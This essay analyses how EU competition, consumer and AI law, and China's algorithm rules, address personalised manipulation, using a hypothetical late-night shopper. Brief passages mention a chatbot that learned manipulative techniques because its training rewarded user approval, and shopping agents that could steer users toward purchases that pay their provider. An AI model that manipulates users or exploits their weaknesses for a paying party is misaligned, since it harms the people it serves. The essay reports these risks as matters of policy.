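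Honest firms also do better when the extras are hard to avoid. If avoiding them took trouble worth $15 instead of $10, the first hotel would need more than three quarters of its guests to be unaware. Southwest Airlines seems to fit, since luggage is hard to do without. For years it advertised "Bags Fly Free" while its American rivals charged for them. In September 2024 it told investors that bag fees would bring in about $1.5 billion a year but cost it $1.8 billion in lost business. It began charging in May 2025 anyway, after pressure from an activist investor.

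Day and Stemler are more optimistic about competition in general. They argue that users could punish manipulative companies by leaving, and that rivals would advertise less manipulative products. Their example is Facebook's introduction of tools for limiting screen time, which they think was probably a response to competition from Snapchat. It might equally have been a response to bad publicity. Meta's later settlement with American states is evidence against their view, since it tied some of the protections for teenagers to similar action by TikTok and YouTube.

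Personalisation makes it harder for an honest rival to compete, because the rival can't warn people about a tactic it never sees. It also changes Gabaix and Laibson's hotel example, because they assumed that a hotel could not turn away informed guests without losing the others too.

Suppose three quarters of guests are unaware, every hotel charges $85, and one hotel has enough data to identify the unaware guests. It offers them a room for $84 and lets the rest go elsewhere. Its rivals are left with informed guests who buy no extras, so they have to charge $100 to break even. The hotel can then raise its price for unaware guests to $99 and still look like the cheapest, although these guests pay $119 with the extras.

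If every hotel had the same data, they would all compete for the unaware guests, whose room price would fall to $80. With the extras, these guests would pay $100, less than the $105 they paid before anyone personalised. In this example, the guests who make the mistake are worst off when only one company knows about it. Competition law might help by giving rivals access to the data, although many people would object to more companies knowing their weaknesses.

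### Treating manipulation as exclusion

Day and Stemler would extend American antitrust law by treating some manipulation as an exclusionary act. People have limited attention, so an app that makes them use it compulsively leaves less for its competitors. One of their examples is Snapchat's "streaks", which count the consecutive days on which two people have sent each other pictures and reset if either misses a day. Someone with a long streak has a reason to keep opening Snapchat even if a better app comes along.

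Courts in competition cases have distinguished coercing customers from persuading them. The drug maker Actavis withdrew a drug shortly before its patent expired, so that patients would have to switch to a nearly identical one with longer protection. A federal appeals court ruled in 2015 that this was coercion. Kodak had won an earlier case about a new camera that didn't work with a competitor's film, partly because it had kept selling its older cameras.

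Those precedents are a problem for Day and Stemler because the rulings depended on whether customers could still buy the alternative, and manipulated customers usually can. A Snapchat user is free to open another app, and a shopper who gives in to a countdown clock could have gone to another shop. Day and Stemler can reply that a choice isn't free if a design has overcome the person's ability to make it. Courts would then have to assess customers' states of mind as well as the products on offer, with all the difficulties this already causes in consumer law.

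Consumer law can also be easier to use against a large company. Day and Stemler cite reports that TurboTax, a tax-filing program, steered people who were entitled to file for free towards versions costing about $120. In 2022 its owner, Intuit, agreed to pay $141 million to settle claims by all 50 states that it had deceived customers. The states did not have to prove that Intuit had market power.

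A nudge, such as putting fruit at eye level in a canteen, influences people by changing how choices are presented without removing any options. Viktorija Morozovaite's *Commercial hypernudging* (2020) describes a "hypernudge" as a nudge delivered by software that predicts how each person will behave and adapts as they respond, often without their noticing.

Voice assistants are a good example, which Morozovaite (2023) examines in *The future of anticompetitive self-preferencing*. Someone who asks a speaker to order batteries may hear only one suggestion, whereas a search page shows many. If the company behind the assistant also sells batteries, it could recommend its own and learn when and how to suggest them to each customer. A few large companies lead the market for these assistants. In the thesis *Taming Digital Influence*, Morozovaite concludes that hypernudging can help powerful companies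 favour their own products and so exclude competitors.

This approach fits existing law better than Day and Stemler's, because authorities already know how to deal with self-preferencing. In 2017 the Commission fined Google €2.4 billion for giving its own shopping service a better place in search results than rival services. But the harm to competition comes from the battery order going to the wrong company. If the assistant learned that its owner buys things when lonely, and shared those orders fairly among all the sellers, no competitor would have grounds to complain.

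### Market power in consumer law

Laux, Wachter and Mittelstadt (2021), in *Neutralizing Online Behavioural Advertising*, propose bringing market power into the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, rather than manipulation into competition law. They target the intermediaries that auction advertising space, where Google runs the leading exchange.

Economic research suggests that the interests of a dominant intermediary and of consumers can conflict. In a hypothetical auction, a sports shop and a bookshop would each pay $4 to reach a person interested in their products and $1 to reach anyone else, and the winner pays the loser's bid. Half of users like sport and half like books. If the intermediary hides which a user likes, both shops bid the average, $2.50, and the winner pays that amount. If it reveals that the user likes sport, the sports shop wins but pays only $1. The intermediary therefore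 earns more by hiding the information that would have got the user a relevant advertisement. It may still want to tell advertisers how much users can afford to pay, which is less likely to benefit users. This result is theoretical, and in practice intermediaries do sell targeting by interest.

Laux and colleagues worry most about the offers people don't see. If the same few companies choose the advertisements on every site, someone they have identified as impulsive may see offers that exploit impulsiveness everywhere online, and seldom a more sensible alternative. Laux and colleagues call such alternatives "non-personalized outside options". In one of their examples, an immigrant who can't yet read the local press sees advertisements on every news site for an expensive language certificate that the authorities don't recognise.

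Under their test, a court would ask two questions:

- How likely is it that these consumers saw an advertisement designed to exploit a predictable weakness?
- How likely is it that they would also have seen relevant advertisements that did not rely on the same profile?

If the answers are "likely" and "unlikely", the practice is probably unfair. The court would judge the practice by the average member of the targeted group and assume that this person has the weakness the advertisement exploits, so it would not need psychological experiments. An intermediary could defend itself by showing that its users see many other advertisements.

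The second question is a useful addition because it considers all the options a person had, not just one message. But people also hear about products from friends, shops and search results, so a company could often argue that the person had alternatives. Duivenvoorde objects that the stricter test would not cover any personalised marketing that doesn't go through companies like Google and Facebook. Sky Betting, for example, sent its offers to RTM by email, using its own records. A small shop that rents its targeting software would also fall outside the test. It is unclear why the shop's customers should get less protection than Google's users if the tactic and the harm are the same.

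Laux and colleagues doubt that more competition alone would solve the problem, because even a smaller advertising network might hold enough data to exploit people.

### What the Digital Markets Act adds

The EU's Digital Markets Act (DMA), which has applied in full since March 2024, avoids some of these difficulties because the Commission doesn't have to define a market or prove an abuse. The DMA sets rules in advance for "gatekeepers", very large companies such as Alphabet, Amazon, Apple and Meta that control important routes between businesses and consumers. The Commission can fine a gatekeeper up to 10% of its worldwide turnover.

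Article 5(2) bars a gatekeeper from combining personal data across its services, or with data from other companies, unless the user consents. The gatekeeper must offer people who refuse a less personalised but equivalent service. This rule is close to what the German authority wanted from Facebook, but it applies to all gatekeepers. It could weaken persuasion profiles by limiting the data that goes into them, although a gatekeeper can still learn a great deal from what someone does on a single service.

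In April 2025 the Commission fined Meta €200 million under this article, one of the first two fines under the DMA. Meta had made Facebook and Instagram users in the EU choose between paying for a subscription and letting it combine their data for personalised advertising. The law requires an equivalent service that uses less data, and the Commission found that Meta had not offered one. In December 2025 Meta committed to giving users the option of less personalised advertising from January 2026.

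The other fine, of €500 million, went to Apple for breaking the DMA's rule on "steering". Under this rule, app developers must be free to direct customers to cheaper offers outside the App Store, and Apple had restricted them. The decision may help people find better prices, but it did not concern how software influences individual users.

Article 13 comes closer to addressing manipulative design. It forbids gatekeepers from undermining people's rights under the DMA by presenting choices in a non-neutral way, or by using an interface to subvert their "autonomy, decision-making, or free choice". A consent screen that wore people down until they let Meta combine their data would be an obvious target. The Commission has also used the DMA to improve how companies present choices. On the day it imposed the two fines, it closed an investigation into Apple after the company made it easier for iPhone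 users to choose a browser and change their default apps.

However, Article 13 protects only the choices that the DMA creates. It would not stop Amazon, a gatekeeper, from showing a misleading countdown clock only to shoppers likely to panic, because the DMA gives them no specific right to shop without one. The Commission would have to leave that practice to consumer law or the Digital Services Act.

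Article 15 of the DMA could help with such a case, because it requires every gatekeeper to give the Commission an independently audited description of how it profiles consumers, and to publish an overview. The description may help investigators work out which records to ask for, though it won't show what a particular shopper saw. Other companies, including most shops, lenders and betting sites, have no such duty under the DMA.

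## Rules drafted with personalised systems in mind

Most shops, lenders and betting sites are not gatekeepers, so consumer law matters most for them. The European Commission now proposes to rewrite that law. The proposal stems from the Fitness Check, a review the Commission published in October 2024 of how the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive (UCPD) and two other consumer directives had worked between 2017 and 2023. One concern was personalised advertising that exploits people's money troubles, personal problems or low moods.

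The review's findings partly support both sides of the debate. The European Commission's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026) summarises the review as finding that the three directives were still necessary and that their broad principles had given businesses enough certainty. The review also found gaps and legal doubts that significantly affected consumers and businesses.

The Commission presented its proposed Digital Fairness Act (DFA) on 11 November 2026. It would replace the UCPD with a regulation, which would apply directly throughout the EU without national implementing laws. The DFA would keep the general tests for unfair, misleading and aggressive practices, as well as the existing blacklist. A new chapter would add rules for digital practices, and breaking any of them would automatically count as unfair. An authority that proved a breach would not also have to show that the average consumer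 would have decided differently.

The Commission estimates in its impact assessment that the measures could prevent €13.7 billion a year in harm to consumers. That figure includes the value of lost time, unlike its earlier estimate of €7.9 billion in financial harm.

### Scrolling, vulnerability and interfaces

Article 3(3) would state that continuing to use a service is a transactional decision, which would settle the argument over whether scrolling can be one. This would turn the Commission's 2021 guidance into binding law, but an authority that objected to a feed would still have to show what was unfair about it.

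Article 5(3) changes the list of things that can make a consumer vulnerable. The directive names infirmity, age and credulity. The proposal replaces infirmity with disability and adds any "specific misfortune or circumstance of such gravity as to impair the consumer's judgment". The UCPD already uses similar words in its rules on aggressive practices. Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, welcome the change because it recognises that vulnerability can come from a person's circumstances as well as from belonging to a category.

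How much it helps will depend on how "gravity" is interpreted. A recent bereavement would surely qualify, but a nearly empty phone battery probably would not. In *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*, Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), an adviser at the digital rights network EDRi, complains that being vulnerable is apparently no longer enough, and points out that exhaustion or loneliness can also change how people respond to commercial pressure. Few judges would call an ordinary evening's tiredness grave, although traders can use software to profit from it. The proposal otherwise keeps the substance of the old law, so a regulator would probably still have to identify a vulnerable group and show that the trader could have foreseen the effect on it.

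Article 10 is the broadest of the new rules. It would ban traders from designing, organising or operating an online interface in a way that is "likely to deceive or manipulate consumers" or otherwise materially distorts their economic behaviour. The wording comes from Article 25 of the Digital Services Act (DSA), whose much narrower ban covers only online platforms. As the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) explains, Article 10 would apply to every trader with an online interface. So it would cover the longer cancellation path that Amazon staff once considered for some Prime members, which a rule about advertising would not cover.

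The DSA does not define manipulation, so it would give a court little help with Article 10. The court would also have to decide whose reaction counts, because "consumers" in Article 10 could mean the average consumer, the people who saw the interface, or a few of those people.

A new part of the blacklist avoids both problems by naming ten manipulative designs that would be unlawful in all circumstances. They include fake notifications, repeated attempts to make people reverse a decision, and needlessly complicated ways of refusing. The Commission could add new designs itself, whereas only the EU legislature can change the present blacklist. If researchers documented a harmful form of personalisation, the Commission could ban it without waiting years for a new law.

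Sibony and colleagues support this power but think the Commission should be able to update the whole blacklist, including the part on offline practices. They also think the proposal should instead be called the Unfair Commercial Practices Regulation, since it governs door-to-door selling as well as apps. The blog raises a constitutional doubt, because the EU treaties require the legislature to decide the essential elements of a law itself, and companies could argue that a new outright ban is one of them.

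### What a seller has to know

Two articles deal with personalisation directly. Article 12 would ban advertising based on profiling when the trader knows "with reasonable certainty" that the person is a minor, or when the profiling uses sensitive data, such as data on health or religion. The DSA already has similar rules for online platforms, and Article 12 would extend them to all other traders, including a shop that sells only its own goods.

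Article 13 would ban personalised pricing that is based on profiling and "reasonably likely to cause harm", if the trader knows with reasonable certainty that the customer is a minor or vulnerable. This goes further than the current duty to disclose that a price is personalised. The ban would not stop a shop from charging other adults more because they seem willing to pay, even if they are willing only because they overestimate the product.

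Under both articles, traders would not have to process extra data to find out whether someone is a minor or vulnerable. This is sensible, since few people would want every shop to investigate their age, health and debts before selling them something. But it also lets a seller avoid the ban by not finding out. According to the blog, the prohibitions are narrower than they appear from the headlines.

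The threshold is awkward for software that deals in probabilities. Suppose that a furniture shop's system finds 1,000 customers who each have a 70% chance of being in a vulnerable state, and that the shop adds €50 to the price they see. If the estimates are accurate and everyone buys, the shop takes an extra

1,000 × 70% × €50 = €35,000

from vulnerable people. It can be almost sure that it is overcharging hundreds of them. Yet for any one customer it has only 70% confidence, and a court might not call that reasonable certainty. A more accurate system would put the shop in more legal danger, so the shop would have a reason to stop improving the part of its model that recognises vulnerable people.

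The shop might not even have the 70% estimate, because many systems never label a state such as debt or distress. It could then say that it knew only which customers would accept a higher price. A regulator could reply that a company knows what its software has inferred, but the courts would have to accept that argument for Article 13 to have much effect on such systems.

### An off-switch for adults

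Article 17 covers features that can lead to compulsive or excessive use, such as autoplay, endless scrolling, streaks and certain interactions with AI. For the most part, companies would have to let people turn these features off. The Commission could add features to the list.

In its impact assessment, the Commission considered requiring companies to switch such features off by default for everyone, according to Domínguez de Olazábal. It rejected that option, partly because it might disrupt business models and spoil the experience for consumers. Among respondents to the Commission's consultation who wanted EU action on addictive design, 58% preferred to opt in to these features. Because the figure covers only people who wanted action, it is not a guide to what consumers in general think.

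Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for digital policy, defended the choice by arguing that many adults like such features, for example a streak that helps them keep exercising or practising a language (Stroebele Romero, 2026, *Wie die EU Verbraucher im Internet schützen will*). Virkkunen said the option to turn them off must be "very visible". The Commission has proposed a ban for children in a separate law, the Kids Act.

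Two members of the European Parliament think this asks too much of users. Katarina Barley, a Social Democrat, wants the features off by default. Kim van Sparrentak, who will negotiate the law for the Greens, fears that the switch will become another "stupid cookie banner" and says that technology companies had asked for an opt-out. Domínguez de Olazábal also compares the controls to cookie banners, and expects people to grow tired of them and industry to use that irritation to argue for weaker rules.

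Experience with the AdChoices scheme and Apple's tracking question suggests that the design of an opt-out matters a great deal. Article 29 of the proposal should help, because it would ban interface designs that undermine the new rules, such as an off-switch placed behind five menus. But even an excellent switch helps someone with a compulsion less than a good default does, because that person has to decide to use the switch and then leave it alone.

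Autoplay, endless scrolling and streaks also work much the same way for everybody. A person who turned off autoplay would still open the app to a video that software had picked for them. Domínguez de Olazábal noted that the Commission had alleged only days earlier that TikTok's recommender system caused harm, and asked why similar practices elsewhere in the digital economy should not have equally clear rules.

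Another risk is that companies will use the switch as a defence. The proposal bans manipulative interfaces and unfair practices in general, so a feature might break those rules even if people can turn it off. Domínguez de Olazábal wants the legislators to make this clear.

### Agents that shop for people

The proposal also covers software that buys things on a person's behalf. Such an agent could protect people from manipulation, because countdown clocks and tedious cancellation processes don't work on it as they do on people. But if a shop pays the company that runs the agent, the agent could persuade people to buy more effectively than any salesperson they have dealt with.

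Legal 500's *Digital Fairness Act Targets AI Agents* (2026), by lawyers at William Fry, explains how Article 26 would deal with this. When people first use an agent, they would have to choose whether to confirm every contract, only some (say, those above a certain price) or none. They could change this choice at any time. Whatever they chose, the agent would have to ask them before entering any contract in which its provider had a conflict of interest or received a payment for the suggestion. It would also have to disclose the conflict.

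William Fry's lawyers describe this as a duty of loyalty written as a product specification. It gives companies a commercial reason to avoid conflicts, since an agent funded by subscriptions could buy the groceries without interrupting anyone, while one funded by commissions would have to keep asking. The idea is promising because it changes what the company earns from steering people and does not depend on a court recognising manipulation.

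The protection for an individual purchase looks weaker. Labels made little difference in the book-shopping experiment by Salvi and colleagues, and a confirmation page had little effect in the Commission's own experiment. Someone who has just had a pleasant conversation about a sponsored coffee machine will probably confirm the purchase.

Article 26 applies to software that can take actions with legal effects, such as concluding a contract, without human intervention. A chatbot that only recommends products and leaves the customer to press "buy" might fall outside Article 26, but it would still have to comply with Article 10 and the general ban on misleading practices. Article 26 also excludes financial services, where a recommendation skewed by a conflict of interest can cost people far more than it would for a household appliance.

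### Enforcement by the Commission

National authorities enforce the UCPD today, and the Commission coordinates their work. Under the proposal and a companion regulation, the Commission could investigate some large cross-border cases itself and fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide turnover. The main legal reason for turning the directive into a regulation is that the Commission can enforce only rules that apply directly.

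The difference in fines could be large. In coordinated cross-border cases, national law would have to set a maximum fine of at least 4% of the company's turnover in the countries concerned. A company might have worldwide turnover of €10 billion, of which €500 million comes from those countries. A country that set the lowest permitted maximum could fine it at most €20 million, while the Commission could fine it €600 million.

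The Commission would get these powers only for "widespread infringements with a Union dimension". Under the present rules on cooperation, that means practices likely to harm consumers in at least two thirds of member states, together containing at least two thirds of the EU's population. A big platform's software could easily meet this condition, even if it exploited only a few people in each country. National authorities would still handle a lender that operated in two countries, although they have the least money for the investigations that personalised manipulation requires.

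### A late-night offer

The proposal's strengths and gaps are easier to see in a hypothetical case. A woman of forty shops sensibly during the day, but after eleven at night she buys clothes that she later returns or never wears. An online clothes shop has never asked her about this, but its software has detected from her order times, returns and clicking speed that she is much more likely to buy if an offer reaches her late at night and expires soon.

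At 11.40 p.m. a shop's app offers a customer an €80 coat for €64 until midnight. The offer is real, and the price goes back up at midnight. She buys the coat and regrets it in the morning.

| Rule | What an authority would have to show | Likely outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Article 10 (interfaces) | The shop designed or operated its app in a way likely to manipulate consumers | Arguable |
| Article 12 (advertising) | She is a minor, or the shop used sensitive data | Probably fails |
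| Article 13 (pricing) | The price was likely to harm her, and the shop knew with reasonable certainty that she was vulnerable | Probably fails |
| Article 17 (addictive features) | The app has a feature that encourages compulsive or excessive use, and she cannot turn it off | Fails unless the offer is part of such a feature |
| General tests, with Article 5(3) | The offer distorts the decisions of the average consumer, or of the average member of a targeted or vulnerable group | Uncertain |

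Her best chance is Article 10, which covers how a trader operates an interface as well as how it looks. A midnight discount is harmless to most people, but she could argue that the shop manipulated her by choosing whom to show it to and when. The shop would reply that it told the truth, and that most customers who see a short offer late at night can freely decide whether to accept it.

An authority might get around Article 12 by arguing that the shop used sensitive data. The Court of Justice of the EU held in 2022 that information can count as sensitive even if it reveals something sensitive only indirectly. If the shop had labelled her a "compulsive buyer", a regulator could argue that the label was data about her health. That argument is much harder to make here, because the shop has only a number that predicts her response to late offers.

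Under Article 13, she would have to explain how a discount harmed her. The lower price led her to spend €64 she would otherwise have kept, but a judge might find it odd to treat a price cut as the injury. Her late-night impulsiveness may also not be serious enough for the law to treat her as vulnerable.

The case would be easy if the facts were slightly different. If the shop repeated the "midnight" offer every night, the existing ban on false deadlines would apply. If the customer were fifteen and the shop knew it, Article 12 would cover the offer as personalised advertising. In both versions, an authority could prove its case without knowing how she makes decisions.

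The Commission considered a rule that would fit her better. According to the blog, the impact assessment's preferred option included a ban on personalised advertising that exploits consumers' vulnerabilities more generally, but Article 12 contains no such ban. Busch and colleagues recommended one that covered even short-lived emotional states. Under it, an authority could have argued that this woman was vulnerable without first placing her in a protected category. Stroebele Romero quotes a Commission official as saying that personalised advertising remains a "lawful business model", but most of it would have stayed lawful under a ban on exploiting vulnerabilities.

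The case would have been difficult even under a wider ban. Another customer might buy clothes at 11.40 p.m. because her children are finally asleep, and be delighted with everything she buys. The shop's software could send both women the same offer for the same reason. An authority would have to distinguish exploitation from good timing, probably by looking at returns and complaints. The shop in this example already has that evidence, and a rule could reasonably expect the shop to check it.

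Dachwitz (2026), in *Eine verpasste Chance*, thinks the Commission missed a larger opportunity because the proposal leaves online tracking and the trade in personal data largely alone. Netzpolitik, the German news site where Dachwitz writes, has examined the categories the advertising industry sorts people into, which ranged from "Moms who shop like crazy" to gambling addiction. A rule against selling such labels would be easier to enforce than a rule against acting on them, since an investigator could read the label in a broker's catalogue. But a ban on sales would not affect the clothes shop, because it got all the information it needed from its own customer.

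### The AI Act's ban on manipulation

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act, which has applied since February 2025, bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. It also bans systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. Both bans apply only if the practice causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to, as the law firm Osborne Clarke notes in its guide *Digital Regulation*. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

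In some ways this is the law that critics of the average-consumer test have been asking for. It protects "a person or a group of persons", not just an average one. It also covers systems that distort someone's behaviour, even if that was not the objective. The Commission's guidelines of February 2025 accept that a system might learn manipulative techniques that nobody intended, for example because its training rewarded them. The chatbot that Williams and colleagues trained on users' approval illustrates this.

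The late-night shopper would still have trouble using it. The guidelines treat a "social or economic situation" as fairly specific, such as being heavily in debt. They say that loneliness, which anyone may experience, does not qualify by itself. Impulsiveness probably would not qualify either. She could argue under the other prohibition that the shop's technique was purposefully manipulative, but the Act's preamble says that common and lawful commercial practices such as advertising are not in themselves harmful manipulation.

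Then there is the harm. A single coat at €64 is plainly not significant. If she makes two such purchases a month and never returns them, she loses

24 × €64 = €1,536 a year

which might be significant for someone on a low income. The preamble allows for harm that builds up over time, so a regulator could add up her purchases. It could also point to the harm to all the shop's susceptible customers together, since Article 5 covers harm to groups. How far courts will let small losses add up is unclear.

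The Commission's guidelines give a much clearer example: an algorithm that targets people in poor areas who are desperate for money with advertisements for predatory financial products. Article 5 seems to suit such cases, where the product is dangerous and the weakness has a recognisable cause. So far, there is little public sign that anyone is enforcing the two bans against ordinary sellers. National authorities have been able to impose fines only since August 2025, and the threshold of significant harm gives them a reason to try consumer law first.

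### China's rules on recommendation algorithms

China has had rules about personalised systems for longer. Its regulations on recommendation algorithms, which four government agencies issued together, took effect in March 2022 and apply to feeds, search results and shopping sites alike. Several of them correspond to parts of the EU proposal:

- Companies may not design algorithms that lead users into addiction or excessive spending.
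- They must offer users a version that does not depend on their personal characteristics, or an easy way to turn recommendations off.
- Users must be able to choose or delete the tags that a company uses to target them.
- Companies may not use people's habits and preferences to impose unreasonable differences in price.

Of the provisions in these laws, the ban on leading people into excessive spending comes closest to describing what happened to the late-night shopper. It does not refer to an average consumer, set a threshold of significant harm or list vulnerabilities. It also gives little indication of where acceptable selling ends, so the officials who apply it have a great deal of discretion. The pricing rule applies to all companies, unlike the Chinese antitrust guidelines on the same subject, which apply only to dominant ones.

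Chinese regulators have enforced the rules more through registration and campaigns than through published decisions. Companies whose algorithms can influence public opinion must file details of them with the Cyberspace Administration of China. Its first list, published in August 2022, contained 30 algorithms, including some from Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance. In November 2024 the regulators began a campaign against addictive recommendations, feeds that trap people in narrow interests, and prices that exploit loyal customers. They told companies to inspect their own systems first. Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, published an explanation of its recommendation system in 2025.

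These measures show that the rules have had some effect on what companies disclose, but not whether anyone spends less time or money as a result. The penalties are also small. Where no other law sets a fine, a company that designs an addictive algorithm or refuses to provide the off-switch faces at most 100,000 yuan, about $14,000. Other Chinese laws allow much larger fines, and companies there have other reasons to do what regulators ask. Data on how many Chinese users turn off their recommendations would help European legislators decide whether Article 17 is enough.

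One of the best-known Chinese cases on unequal prices was decided under ordinary consumer fraud law, without the new rules. In 2021 a court in Shaoxing ruled against the travel site Ctrip after a top-tier member, who had expected a discount, paid 2,889 yuan for a hotel room that the hotel itself sold for about half as much. She won a refund of the difference and damages of three times that amount. She relied on the hotel's own price and a broken promise, so the court did not have to work out how an algorithm had treated her.

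### The case for using the old law

The Ctrip case would please European business groups, who have argued throughout that the problem is weak enforcement. In *Digital fairness* (2025), sent to the Commission before the proposal, the technology trade association DIGITALEUROPE calls for enforcement and no new law. It argues that existing rules explicitly address everything from false urgency to addictive features and subscription traps. That is true of false urgency, which has been on the blacklist since 2005, but the claim is much less convincing for addictive features, because lawyers still disagree about whether scrolling counts as a transactional decision.

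Reactions to the proposal were similar. *Digital Fairness Act Overlaps With Existing EU Rules* (Peters, 2026) gives the view of CCIA, an association of large technology companies, that the Commission is duplicating rules after promising to cut red tape. The German industry group Bitkom (2026) criticised the extra bureaucracy and asked for more consistent enforcement of existing law. Retailers' associations were milder in EUbusiness' *Digital Fairness Act* (2026), asking legislators to concentrate on genuine gaps and spare businesses that already comply. EUbusiness also published a statement from SMEunited, which represents small firms, warning that overlapping requirements create legal uncertainty and costs.

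Some of this criticism is fair. A manipulative consent screen could fall under data protection law, the DSA, Article 10 and the AI Act, with different authorities in charge of each. Sibony and colleagues do not dispute the proposal's aims, but they also question its coherence. A shop with six employees cannot afford the lawyers that a large platform can hire to sort this out. The overlap is a weaker objection where existing laws leave a gap, such as Article 25 of the DSA, which does not cover shops that sell their own goods.

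Before the proposal appeared, CIPL (2026), a data policy think tank funded by a law firm and member companies, argued that the law should define unfair or manipulative practices precisely and should not base protection on how vulnerable people are or how sensitive their data are. Precise bans are easier to obey and enforce, as the bans on fake countdown clocks and pre-ticked boxes have shown. But nobody can list in advance the tactics that software will find, and it would be hard to write a precise ban on the late-night offer that didn't also ban many welcome discounts.

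In *The Patterns of Digital Deception*, the American legal scholar Gregory Dickinson argues that the old law of fraud and deception is general enough to cope with new technology. Courts ask whether a seller misled a buyer about something that matters, and they can ask this about an app as easily as about a travelling salesman. Dickinson sees the real difficulty as bringing cases, because online deception often takes a little money from many people, few of whom will ever sue. He therefore thinks reform should make it easier to bring those cases.

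Dickinson also objects that a ban on "manipulation" would catch truthful persuasion. Charities show donors a photograph of one hungry child because it works better than statistics, and gyms advertise in January. Both use known human weaknesses to influence people without having to lie. If regulators could punish sellers for being persuasive in the wrong way, sellers would not know what they were allowed to say, and officials would have a lot of discretion over lawful speech. In the United States, such a ban would also face a challenge under the First Amendment, which gives truthful advertising considerable protection.

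The objection is strong against Article 10, whose central word is vague. It is weaker against the idea that a seller can wrong a customer without deceiving them, which is already part of the UCPD's rules on undue influence and the FTC's on unfairness. Under Dickinson's position, the late-night shopper would have to protect herself, because the shop told her the truth. People who think she has a complaint have to explain how her offer differs from the gym's advertisement. The most plausible answer is that the shop could tell from her returns that she kept regretting these purchases, and still targeted her.

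European consumer groups are closer to the Commission than to Dickinson. The day before the proposal, the consumer federation BEUC called it a much-needed tool in *EU's plan to tackle manipulative digital practices will benefit consumers*. But BEUC had earlier asked for more. It wanted companies to switch off personalised offers by default, along with any feature that may cause addiction-like behaviour. The default for offers would have protected the late-night shopper until she chose otherwise. In its *Checklist Towards the Digital Fairness Act* (2026), BEUC also asked for a new definition of the average consumer that reflects everyone's potential vulnerability online, and for a requirement that businesses prove compliance once a consumer points to possible misconduct.

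The proposal now goes to the European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments. Neither had taken a position by mid-November. The Parliament asked for legislation on addictive design in 2023, and the Council recognised in February 2026 "the need to address existing regulatory gaps", so both seem likely to accept some version of the proposal. In the Parliament's consumer committee, the Danish Social Democrat Christel Schaldemose has already questioned the division of consumers into average and vulnerable, saying that most people can be deceived online. Members could propose restoring the wider advertising ban or making Article 17 a default. The new rules would apply 12 months after the final law enters into force, and until then authorities must rely on the UCPD.
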